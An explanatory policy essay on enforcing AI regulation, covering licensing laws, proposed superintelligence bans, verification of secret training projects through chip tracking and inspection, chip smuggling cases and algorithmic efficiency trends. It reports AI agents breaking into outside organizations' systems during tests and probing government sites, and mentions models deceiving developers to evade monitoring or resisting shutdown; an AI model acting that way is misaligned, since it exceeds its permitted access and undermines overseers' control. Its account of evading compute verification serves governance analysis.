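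A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing has no revenue, so Illinois law doesn't count it as a large developer. If it trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, it still has to publish a report when it deploys the model, which means making it available to outsiders for ordinary use. If it keeps the model for itself, its main remaining duties are to report serious incidents and not to mislead people about catastrophic risks. The law doesn't apply to government laboratories, because it defines a "person" to include only nongovernmental organizations and individuals.

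A developer working in secret would in practice escape all five rules, since each depends largely on developers identifying themselves. The state laws also leave enforcement largely to state attorneys general. According to Wilson Sonsini, the New York and Illinois laws expressly bar private citizens from suing under them.

The accord has no legal force. Its commitments are voluntary, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*, an Associated Press report from September 2026. In June, Trump signed an executive order creating a process for companies to share models with the government before release, but participation is also voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

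### Changing the law instead of breaking it

A large company seldom needs to defy a law, because it can try to have the law changed. Regulation can therefore fail in ways that a count of violations would miss. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over it, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

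The industry doesn't always win, though. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed an AI law that a technology trade group had asked him to veto, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

The November elections improved the prospects for a federal law. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, but not the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House. It would require audits, safety assessments and incident reports from developers that train above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic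 risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Unlike the 2024 bill's ban on release, that emergency power would cover a model that its developer never intended to release. But the Secretary would have to know about the model and show that the danger was imminent, which might be hard to prove before anything had gone wrong.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. The original would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, but her version would let stricter state laws stand. It would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build better ones with little human involvement. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

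### Forbidding a result or forbidding the means

A licensing law can start with a compute threshold, such as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, because it only has to specify who must apply, which is much easier than defining the superintelligence that a ban would prohibit.

Descriptions of the Sanders and Casar bill show how hard it is to define which AI to ban. The sponsors' summary includes any AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Los Angeles Times describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The criteria listed by Crowell & Moring include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured computers and resist being shut down. The ban might cover models that companies already use if any one of these abilities were enough, but if a model needed all of them, a developer could stay legal by leaving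 one out.

Even a precise definition would leave a problem with timing. A developer has no instrument that shows how close a half-trained model is to superintelligence, so she may find out only after training. If the model is as dangerous as supporters of the ban fear, a trial in court may then come too late. According to its sponsors' summary, the ban also covers an AI that somebody could easily modify to reach the forbidden level, which requires predicting the results of work that nobody has done yet.

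A prosecutor could instead try to prove that a company attempted to build superintelligence. Some companies have made this easy by announcing that they are building it, as Leahy and Alfour point out in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. But under a ban, their lawyers would tell them to stop using the word, and they could continue the same research while describing it as work on a better assistant.

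A ban on inputs avoids these problems, since inspectors can count chips and buildings. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Leahy and Alfour, who work for the campaign group ControlAI, want to prohibit superintelligence but oppose this kind of ban. They argue that companies would put the money into better algorithms, use the data centres they already have, or build new ones abroad.

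Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates that training the early language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 and that training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Cheaper hardware explains part of that nearly 600-fold drop. A limit on building new data centers would not stop improvements to the hardware and training methods used in existing ones.

Some politicians would ban a specific method of AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator, wants to ban AI systems from designing more capable AI systems, according to Crowell & Moring. An inspector inside a company could check its records for this before anyone builds a superintelligence. But engineers already use AI to write much of their code, so lawmakers would have to decide how much AI help to allow.

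The authority should probably use compute to decide whom it examines, and tests to decide what it allows. The compute threshold can be fairly low, because crossing it means only that the developer has to answer questions. A developer who found a method that needs less compute could still stay below the threshold. The 2024 bill would have made the Commerce Department suggest changes to its definition at least every two years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls ninefold in two years, so the authority would have to revise its threshold much more often.

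### When the licensed developer is the careless one

In the summer of 2026, models from three of the companies most likely to get a licence got into other organizations' systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI later acknowledged that they had entered four other online services. During tests run by outside firms, Anthropic's models got into the real systems of three organizations. A Meta model hacked another company after someone set up a test incorrectly. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarizes these incidents, which Sanders gave as a reason for his bill.

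These developers are among the richest in the world and have large safety teams, yet they failed to keep their models inside a test, which is good evidence that they weren't careful enough. The incidents also complicate the case for licensing, because an authority would demand more tests of dangerous abilities, and such tests can themselves be dangerous. An authority that examined a model only when it was about to be released would act too late to prevent such incidents, so they support the development licence that Anderljung and colleagues thought might be necessary.

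The incidents aren't evidence that these companies would defy the law. No licensing authority had forbidden the tests or ordered the companies to stop. The companies disclosed what happened, and some paused work without a legal order. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber tests and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training again after its agents probed US government websites, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

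Sanders's office complained in early September that none of the big companies had taken meaningful steps to honour their promises to pause. That was a little harsh, given what OpenAI and Anthropic had done in August. But the companies chose what to stop and when to start again, and nobody could have forced them to stay paused.

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise without breaking the law. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This suggests that a company's caution depends partly on what its rivals do, which is an argument for a rule that binds them all.

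Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have also called for more government oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, the Daily Herald reported. Their support suggests that they would obey a similar law, but they risk little by supporting disclosure rules with a maximum penalty of a few million dollars. Their support is much weaker evidence that they would comply if an authority refused to license a model on which they had spent billions.

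A company with so much to lose would still be more likely to sue, lobby for an exemption or present its test results in the best possible light than to defy the law outright. A licensing authority therefore needs independent information more than harsher punishments.

Illinois may not get that information. Its law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, such as damage of more than $1 billion. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if the deception greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might meet none of these conditions, in which case the law wouldn't require the developer to report it.

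## Whether a secret AI project can be detected

Governments can enforce a licensing law or a treaty only against AI projects they know about. People who say that limits bind only the law-abiding expect determined violators to stay hidden. Supporters of a treaty expect inspectors to find them, and supporters of licensing expect suppliers or employees to report them. Each group could be right about some projects, because a data centre that draws as much power as a city is much harder to hide than a few racks of chips.

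Two long studies cover most of the methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check on each other if either were willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Aaron Scher later worked on the draft treaty. Baker and colleagues (2025) took up a similar question and analysed more than 20 methods. They checked their findings for mistakes through 18 interviews with specialists in fields such as computer security and international relations.

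Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors with enough access could do much of the verification today, although most of the technology needs years of development. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, inspectors' interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

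A violator can misuse chips in a data centre that inspectors know about, or use chips they don't know about, and will choose whichever is safer. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of the cheating at known sites but find only 20 per cent of hidden sites, the violator's chance of being caught is about 20 per cent.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking advanced AI chips instead of searching for the data centres that house them. Fewer than 20 factories make these chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which probably contain none. Owners would list their chips in a register, as in the draft treaty, and inspectors would check a random sample. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up the register within a year if they wanted to.

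A system for tracking chips would be weakest for chips sold before it existed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million. Many of those probably belong to ordinary companies that don't publish what they buy. But a million is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and a million H100s could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about ten days.

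Once a chip is registered, someone has to check that it stays where it should be. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare ways to do this. They rate shipping documents low because people forge them and hide behind complicated company structures. Site visits are well established and effective but need many staff. Video inspections are cheaper, though a cheat might use AI to fake the video.

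They also suggest a method that no export authority uses yet, in which an official picks a chip's serial number at random and gives the owner a day or two to send that chip to the nearest American embassy or consulate. This wouldn't disrupt a data centre much, since large operators already replace some faulty chips every year. If an owner had secretly moved a tenth of its chips abroad, 30 such requests would have a 96 per cent chance of revealing at least one missing chip. The chance would be 26 per cent if it had moved only a hundredth of them.

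A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within ten milliseconds means that the chip is within roughly 1,000 kilometres. Engineers have built a prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, a tiny sum for the industry. But the method can't track a chip packed in a crate or stored in a warehouse, and a skilled attacker might falsify the result. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the secret keys in existing chips are safe from a powerful state.

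Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is. Somebody in another country may be renting it for a forbidden training run.

### Watching a known data centre

Security features inside the chips could give inspectors the most information. A chip could keep a signed record of the code and data it processed, and inspectors could check that record without seeing the company's secrets. Several chip designers already sell early versions of these features, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat them. One hardware expert told Baker's team that security researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had got hold of. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws after making the chip, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that these methods are feasible in principle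 but "unevenly mature in practice".

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them purely for security and attach them to existing chips. A network tap would copy a sample of the data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the work the company had declared. Manufacturers would have to redesign some of the most advanced equipment in the data centre for taps to monitor all of that data. Simpler taps would monitor only part of the data.

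Power meters and other sensors could help check whether a site did only the work the company declared. If that work should have taken 80,000 chips and the site used as much electricity as 100,000, the company would have to explain the difference. Inspectors who rerun some of the declared work, as the draft treaty suggests, would need computers that both sides trust. The sensor checks are limited by the precision of the measurements. If the measurements at a site with 100,000 chips were uncertain by 5 per cent, the company could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which in a year could do almost a fifth of the Grok 4 run.

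All this equipment needs the owner's cooperation, and the owner will worry that a rival's sensor can also spy. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the designs and take random samples apart. Nobody knows how well such devices would work against a government until engineers have built them and tried to defeat them.

### Looking for hidden buildings

A satellite can photograph a rival's territory without permission. A large data centre is recognisable mostly by its cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's account of this with the time each site would need to repeat the Grok 4 run, at 246 million chip-hours.

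| H100 chips | Approximate power | Time to repeat the Grok 4 run | Appearance if nobody disguises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 3.4 months | A very large industrial site |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 2.8 years | Unusually large cooling plant for the size of the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 28 years | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 280 years | Fits in a 12-metre container, with nothing distinctive outside |

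Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that satellites can detect data centres as small as about 10 megawatts comes from a single test. Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in his sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but the owners of the data centres in the sample weren't trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a secret site with 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers of verification.

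Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre uses a steady amount of power day and night, which is unusual for a business. But cryptocurrency mines do the same, and the US government has identified 137 of them in the United States. At a tenth of a megawatt, the site would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. The method also depends on utilities sharing their records, so it is much more useful to a government investigating at home than to one investigating a rival.

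Each of the small sites in the table would take decades to do a frontier training run alone, but a group of them might do one much faster. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to become better at distributed training, which spreads one run over several places. They imagine 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if spreading the work required 30 per cent more computation, the 20 sites could repeat the Grok 4 run in a little over four months.

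Using more sites also creates more chances of discovery. If each of twenty sites had a 5 per cent chance of being discovered in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one being discovered would be 64 per cent. Another reason to track the chips is that all of these sites must obtain them.

### People who know

To show how many people a developer might have to trust to keep a forbidden project secret, Baker and colleagues collected the number of contributors named in AI companies' papers. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287, not counting the staff of Microsoft, which supplied the computers. Meta's paper on Llama 3 names 529, and Google's paper on Gemini names 1,254. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one would report it is 94 per cent.

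A careful violator would hire fewer people and choose them for loyalty. If each of 20 people has the same 1 per cent chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one of them does is only 18 per cent. AI may also take over much of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could report the project. People would still have to build and maintain the data centre, though, and they may never have chosen to join a secret project.

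Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Governments could let staff report anonymously, pay them rewards, and have inspectors meet them regularly in person. Inspectors could also interview employees, who might contradict one another even if nobody meant to reveal anything. Baker and colleagues say both methods are simple and have good precedents, but are unsure how well they would work. A government that runs a secret project can monitor its staff and punish their families if they talk.

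Intelligence agencies can look for secret AI projects without the other side's cooperation by recruiting informants, intercepting messages and breaking into computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that they also trace payments for chip rentals and hiring, and run sting operations in which an agent pretends to recruit researchers for an illegal project. Stings could deter a curious researcher who isn't sure whether a job offer is real, but they are less likely to help against a state laboratory that recruits from its own army. Agencies also dislike revealing how they learned of a violation, which makes it harder to convince other governments that it happened.

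### The evidence from chip smuggling

American export controls on AI chips are the best real test of detection so far. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has a small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, slightly less than it cost to train Grok 4.

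Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counted four federal cases since 2025 over alleged smuggling of Nvidia equipment to China, and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) described five. The alleged methods are common among smugglers and include companies that looked legitimate, false paperwork and shipments through Southeast Asia. In September 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of a newer Nvidia chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

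The largest American case began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. He pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that the defendants showed inspectors replicas of servers they had already sent to China. Avellar and Grunewald, who describe this allegation, recommend that inspectors check whether the equipment actually runs, which takes more time and skill than reading labels.

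In October, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company. Prosecutors say he and others smuggled $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that one order was for 27 servers with H100 chips and cost about $7.6 million. If all the servers were similar and had the usual eight chips each, the group would have shipped about 8,500 chips.

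At about the same price, $2 billion would buy about 57,000 chips, so the Super Micro case could involve at least that many if the allegations are true. That is about 0.3 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. It is a minimum for all smuggling, because prosecutors can't count the shipments they missed. About a million chips, or 5 per cent of the world's total, would be left without a known owner, and smugglers may have moved an unknown share of those.

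Even if the controls kept 99 per cent of the world's chips in the right hands, the remaining 1 per cent would be about 200,000 chips, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about seven weeks. Those chips would probably be scattered among many buyers, and satellites could see any site where someone gathered them. The site would have far less computing capacity than Colossus 2, but it would still be a threat if a model of Grok 4's size were already dangerous.

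Some chips may reach the wrong users without anyone smuggling them into China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation, which found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. To learn who ends up using such chips, an authority would have to check the sellers' customers and audit what cloud companies rent out. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as moderately effective.

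The American government has started to tighten its rules on chip exports. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department said it would require licences to ship advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for companies with American headquarters. The Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some way of verifying their location, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Nvidia has also demanded that some foreign cloud companies check where their chips are. Together, these measures would close some of the routes that prosecutors describe, but they would do little about chips already in China.

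The cases show that large amounts of controlled hardware can disappear for a long time under weak enforcement. They don't show what an authority could do with more funding or the right to inspect Chinese data centres.

### Why it helps to slow a project down

Suppose the authorities have a 30 per cent chance of discovering a secret project each year. A project that takes one year escapes 70 per cent of the time. One that takes five years has to escape five times in a row, and the chance of that is

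0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 17%.

Scher and Thiergart want controls to make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. The table shows the effect on a run that normally takes three months.

| Slowdown | Length of the run | Chance of escaping discovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 91% |
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 41% |
| 100 times | 25 years | About 1 in 7,500 |

The 30 per cent figure is invented, but the pattern holds for any steady chance of discovery. Chip controls can therefore be useful even if they only delay a violator, because the delay gives whistleblowers and spies more time to expose the project. Spies would probably miss a three-month project but have a good chance of finding one that lasts for years. A violator who fears discovery may also avoid buying more chips, which keeps the project slow.

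The 25-year estimate assumes that methods don't improve. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, a violator who waits for better methods before starting could finish in about four years, including the wait.

The calculation also assumes that a slow project is as easy to find as a fast one, and it may not be. If the violator is slow because he has a hundredth of the chips, his site is smaller and he needs fewer people. If his yearly chance of discovery also falls to a hundredth, from 30 per cent to 0.3 per cent, he escapes 93 per cent of the time over 25 years. That is slightly more often than in the three-month run, so slowing him down has not made him more likely to be caught. If the yearly chance falls only to 3 per cent, he escapes 47 per cent of the time.

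The truth probably lies between these cases. Even a tiny project needs a supplier and someone who understands its purpose, so the risk of exposure by informants should fall more slowly than the number of chips. But the risk of detection by satellite may disappear below some size. Slowing a project makes detection more likely only to the extent that its yearly risk of detection falls proportionally less than its speed.

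A 30 per cent average can also combine violators with very different chances of discovery. If half of them are careless, with a 60 per cent chance of discovery each year, and the other half are so well hidden that nobody will ever find them, the average in the first year is still 30 per cent. But after five years just over half of the projects remain undetected, compared with 17 per cent if every project had the same 30 per cent chance of discovery each year. Governments with experienced secret services are the most likely to be in the well-hidden half, and they can also afford the most chips.

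There may also be many projects. If ten independent groups each run a five-year project with a 17 per cent chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one escapes is 84 per cent. With the full hundredfold slowdown and a steady 30 per cent yearly risk of detection, that chance would be about 0.1 per cent. Detection can therefore resolve Bostrom's worry about a world with many capable actors only if something also keeps each of them slow.

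### From discovery to response

Detecting a secret AI project, for example in a satellite photograph, does not by itself stop the developer. Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about verification, but their studies largely leave out the enforcement that follows a discovery.

If governments need six months to confirm a discovery, agree on a response and carry it out, they have to find the project at least six months before it finishes. With a 30 per cent yearly chance of discovery, this delay raises a one-year project's chance of success from 70 to 84 per cent, and a three-month project always succeeds. The delay matters little for a five-year project, whose chance of success rises from 17 to about 20 per cent.

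*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar problem in a mathematical model of two rival countries that pause frontier AI. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly restarts needs less and less time to reach the frontier where both stopped, and the other has less time to respond. In the model, the pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring makes the pause last until about the 32nd month. That figure depends on Gan's assumptions, but it is a reason to develop cheap monitoring before signing an agreement.

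Uncertain evidence slows the response further. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. If a test wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 1,325 data centres, investigators would have to sort through about 66 false alarms while looking for one secret project. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments respond in steps, first requesting an explanation and then moving on to closer inspections, a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. This is sensible, but each step gives a guilty party more time.

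The last step is fairly easy inside a country, because the police can enter the building and take the chips, but it is often harder across a border. The shipments that prosecutors describe were about two years old when Lui was arrested. An American court could imprison him if he is convicted, and that might deter smugglers, but it couldn't bring back chips from China.

The last step against a state would be sanctions, sabotage or a military strike. A government has little reason to take such threats seriously if it expects its rivals to argue about the evidence until its training run is over.

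## How soon small groups could build powerful AI

Inspectors have a good chance of finding a project that needs 100,000 chips, but not one that needs 16. Chip controls can therefore restrain a reckless developer only while powerful AI needs a lot of chips, and estimates of how long that will last differ by years.

Three trends are making it easier for small groups to build powerful AI. Researchers are finding methods that need less computing, chips are getting cheaper, and some companies publish finished models that anyone can run. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many sites, which makes the computing easier to hide but doesn't reduce it.

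### How fast better methods reduce the computing

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to reach a fixed level of capability. Better algorithms and better training data both raise it. The main estimates of the yearly gain range from about threefold to sixtyfold.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his colleagues made the lowest of these estimates in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). From 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of a little under threefold a year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

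Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 standard tests to give each of 179 models a single capability score, C. They assumed that

C = k ln F + b,

where F is the training compute, k is how strongly capability responds to compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). They put Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives a gain of about sixfold a year. The weak point is k, because they could estimate it from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. The full range runs from 1 (no gain at all) to 50.

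Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got the highest figures with a simpler method. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model needed to reach each of several capability levels between 2023 and 2025. The median gain in efficiency was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was about 60-fold.

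Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates count different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model processes huge amounts of text. Scher's figures also include gains from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as reasoning through problems.

Scher also measures how little compute followers need to match a capability somebody has already reached. A follower can train a small model on a larger model's answers, which engineers call distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities using 3 per cent of its training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, to isolate the relationship between compute and capability. Scher's measure is more relevant to reckless followers, as long as they have a leader to copy.

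Scher's method is also very sensitive to unusual models. At one capability level, it gives a gain of 30,000-fold a year. This is partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached that level with an enormous amount of compute and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less. The method wrongly counts that difference as a week's progress. When Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, the weighted average fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers trained them for the tests, or because they use more compute for each answer.

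Still, threefold is probably too low an estimate for catching up. Scher compares two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second was released seven and a half months later and did better with about a tenth of the training compute. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic called the method unreliable but expected the compute needed to reach one high score to fall about thirteenfold in a year.

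The price of running models suggests a slower rate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that efficiency improved about threefold a year, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds this consistent with the 2024 training estimate, but warns that the price data come from two tests and a few open models over a short period.

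Ho's own best guess is now tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He gives it in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, where he admits that it might change from day to day. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with a wider range of 2 to 200.

### What the rates mean for a small cluster

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls by a factor of R in ln R / ln g years. With g = 3, a thousandfold reduction takes 6.3 years. The table gives the time for four values of R.

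| Yearly gain | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,750-fold | 350,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 6.8 years | 11.6 years |
| 6× | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.2 years | 7.1 years |
| 16× | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 2.7 years | 4.6 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.8 years | 3.1 years |

If better methods cut the computation needed to match Grok 4 by a factor of 1,750, somebody could train such a model in a year on 16 H100 chips, the most that the draft treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored. That training run could start in early 2028 if methods improve 16-fold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, but not until 2032 if they improve threefold a year. The last column shows the same calculation for a hypothetical superintelligence that would take 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP to train with today's methods.

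Any fixed compute threshold becomes less strict as training methods improve. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and does substantially better on a test of general knowledge. A limit set at GPT-3's compute would therefore have allowed a much better model five years later. Scher and colleagues estimate that training a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, took about 5×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, five times the draft treaty's limit. If training became six times more efficient each year, a developer could legally train an equally capable model within a year.

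The authorities could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would bring more people's computers under inspection. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that compute controls would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Peter Barnett, another of the draft treaty's writers, adds that some models become more capable when they run for longer, which a limit on training doesn't cover. But if these longer runs take a great deal of computing, they may be practical only on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

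The table also assumes that small clusters benefit from better methods as much as large ones do, but they may not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about six times as efficient with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3×10<sup>16</sup>. Extending the trend to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from a few inventions that help mainly in large runs.

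This is good news for regulators, but it may not help them much with a cluster of 16 H100s. In a year, such a cluster can do roughly 3×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is tiny for a frontier developer but far more than any of those experiments used. At around that scale, Gundlach and colleagues' results imply a gain of about 2.2-fold a year, so a thousandfold fall would take between eight and nine years. They extrapolated a very long way to get this rate, and they didn't test improvements in post-training.

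*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to exploit them. Capabilities would then stop improving soon after compute stopped growing. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were working on large runs. A violator with 16 chips would look for methods suited to small runs.

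### Cheaper chips

As chips get cheaper, more people can afford to break a limit set in FLOP, though the limit keeps its meaning because a training run still takes the same number of operations. If the price of computing halves every two years, the computing power of 16 H100s would fall in price from $500,000 to about $16,000 after ten years, even if nobody improved the methods.

A halving of hardware prices every two years is slow compared with the faster estimates of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year, falling hardware prices cut the wait for a thousandfold drop in cost from 6.3 years to 4.8. If algorithms improve 60-fold a year, the wait shortens by only about seven weeks. Hardware prices therefore matter most if algorithmic progress is slow or if a law slows it.

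More chips also end up outside the largest data centres. Barnett points out that most of the world's AI chips are still in the United States, but the number in smaller countries is growing fast. He recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent chips instead, so that the chips stay where inspectors can find them. The controls would weaken far more if AI chips could be made without today's giant factories, but he thinks this is unlikely soon because new manufacturing processes have usually taken decades to mature.

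### Models that anyone can download

A small group that can't train a powerful model may be able to download one. Barnett says a frontier model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

The best open-weight models aren't far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they had trailed by an average of four months since January, compared with about three in its October 2025 estimate. These figures may be too low. According to *How far behind are open models*, the gap is almost twice as large on tests that developers can't see in advance as on public tests.

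The lag in computer hacking matters more for security. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier measurements. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as a Claude model from February on short tasks and matched one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. By October Z.ai had a newer model, GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI placed six to seven months behind. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so Epoch AI's figure doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

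A company that offers its model online can refuse a dangerous request or close a customer's account. It loses that power when it publishes the model's parameters, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can easily bypass the safeguards built into an open model.

Publishing a model is also permanent. The parameters of the largest open models take up around a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable hard drive. Once thousands of people have downloaded the file, the authorities would have to find every copy, and nobody can prove they haven't kept one. Even an unpublished model is hard to destroy with certainty. Barnett explains that developers make many copies across many chips during training, and calls verifiably deleting a model an unsolved problem. A government that closed an offending laboratory might therefore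 never be sure it had removed the danger.

But large companies train the open-weight models that small groups use, and those companies are much easier to find than the groups are. Requiring developers to get a licence before they publish a model could restrain many potential violators by regulating a few firms. The requirement would have to cover Z.ai and other Chinese developers as well as American ones, and it would not affect models already online.

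### Sharing ideas

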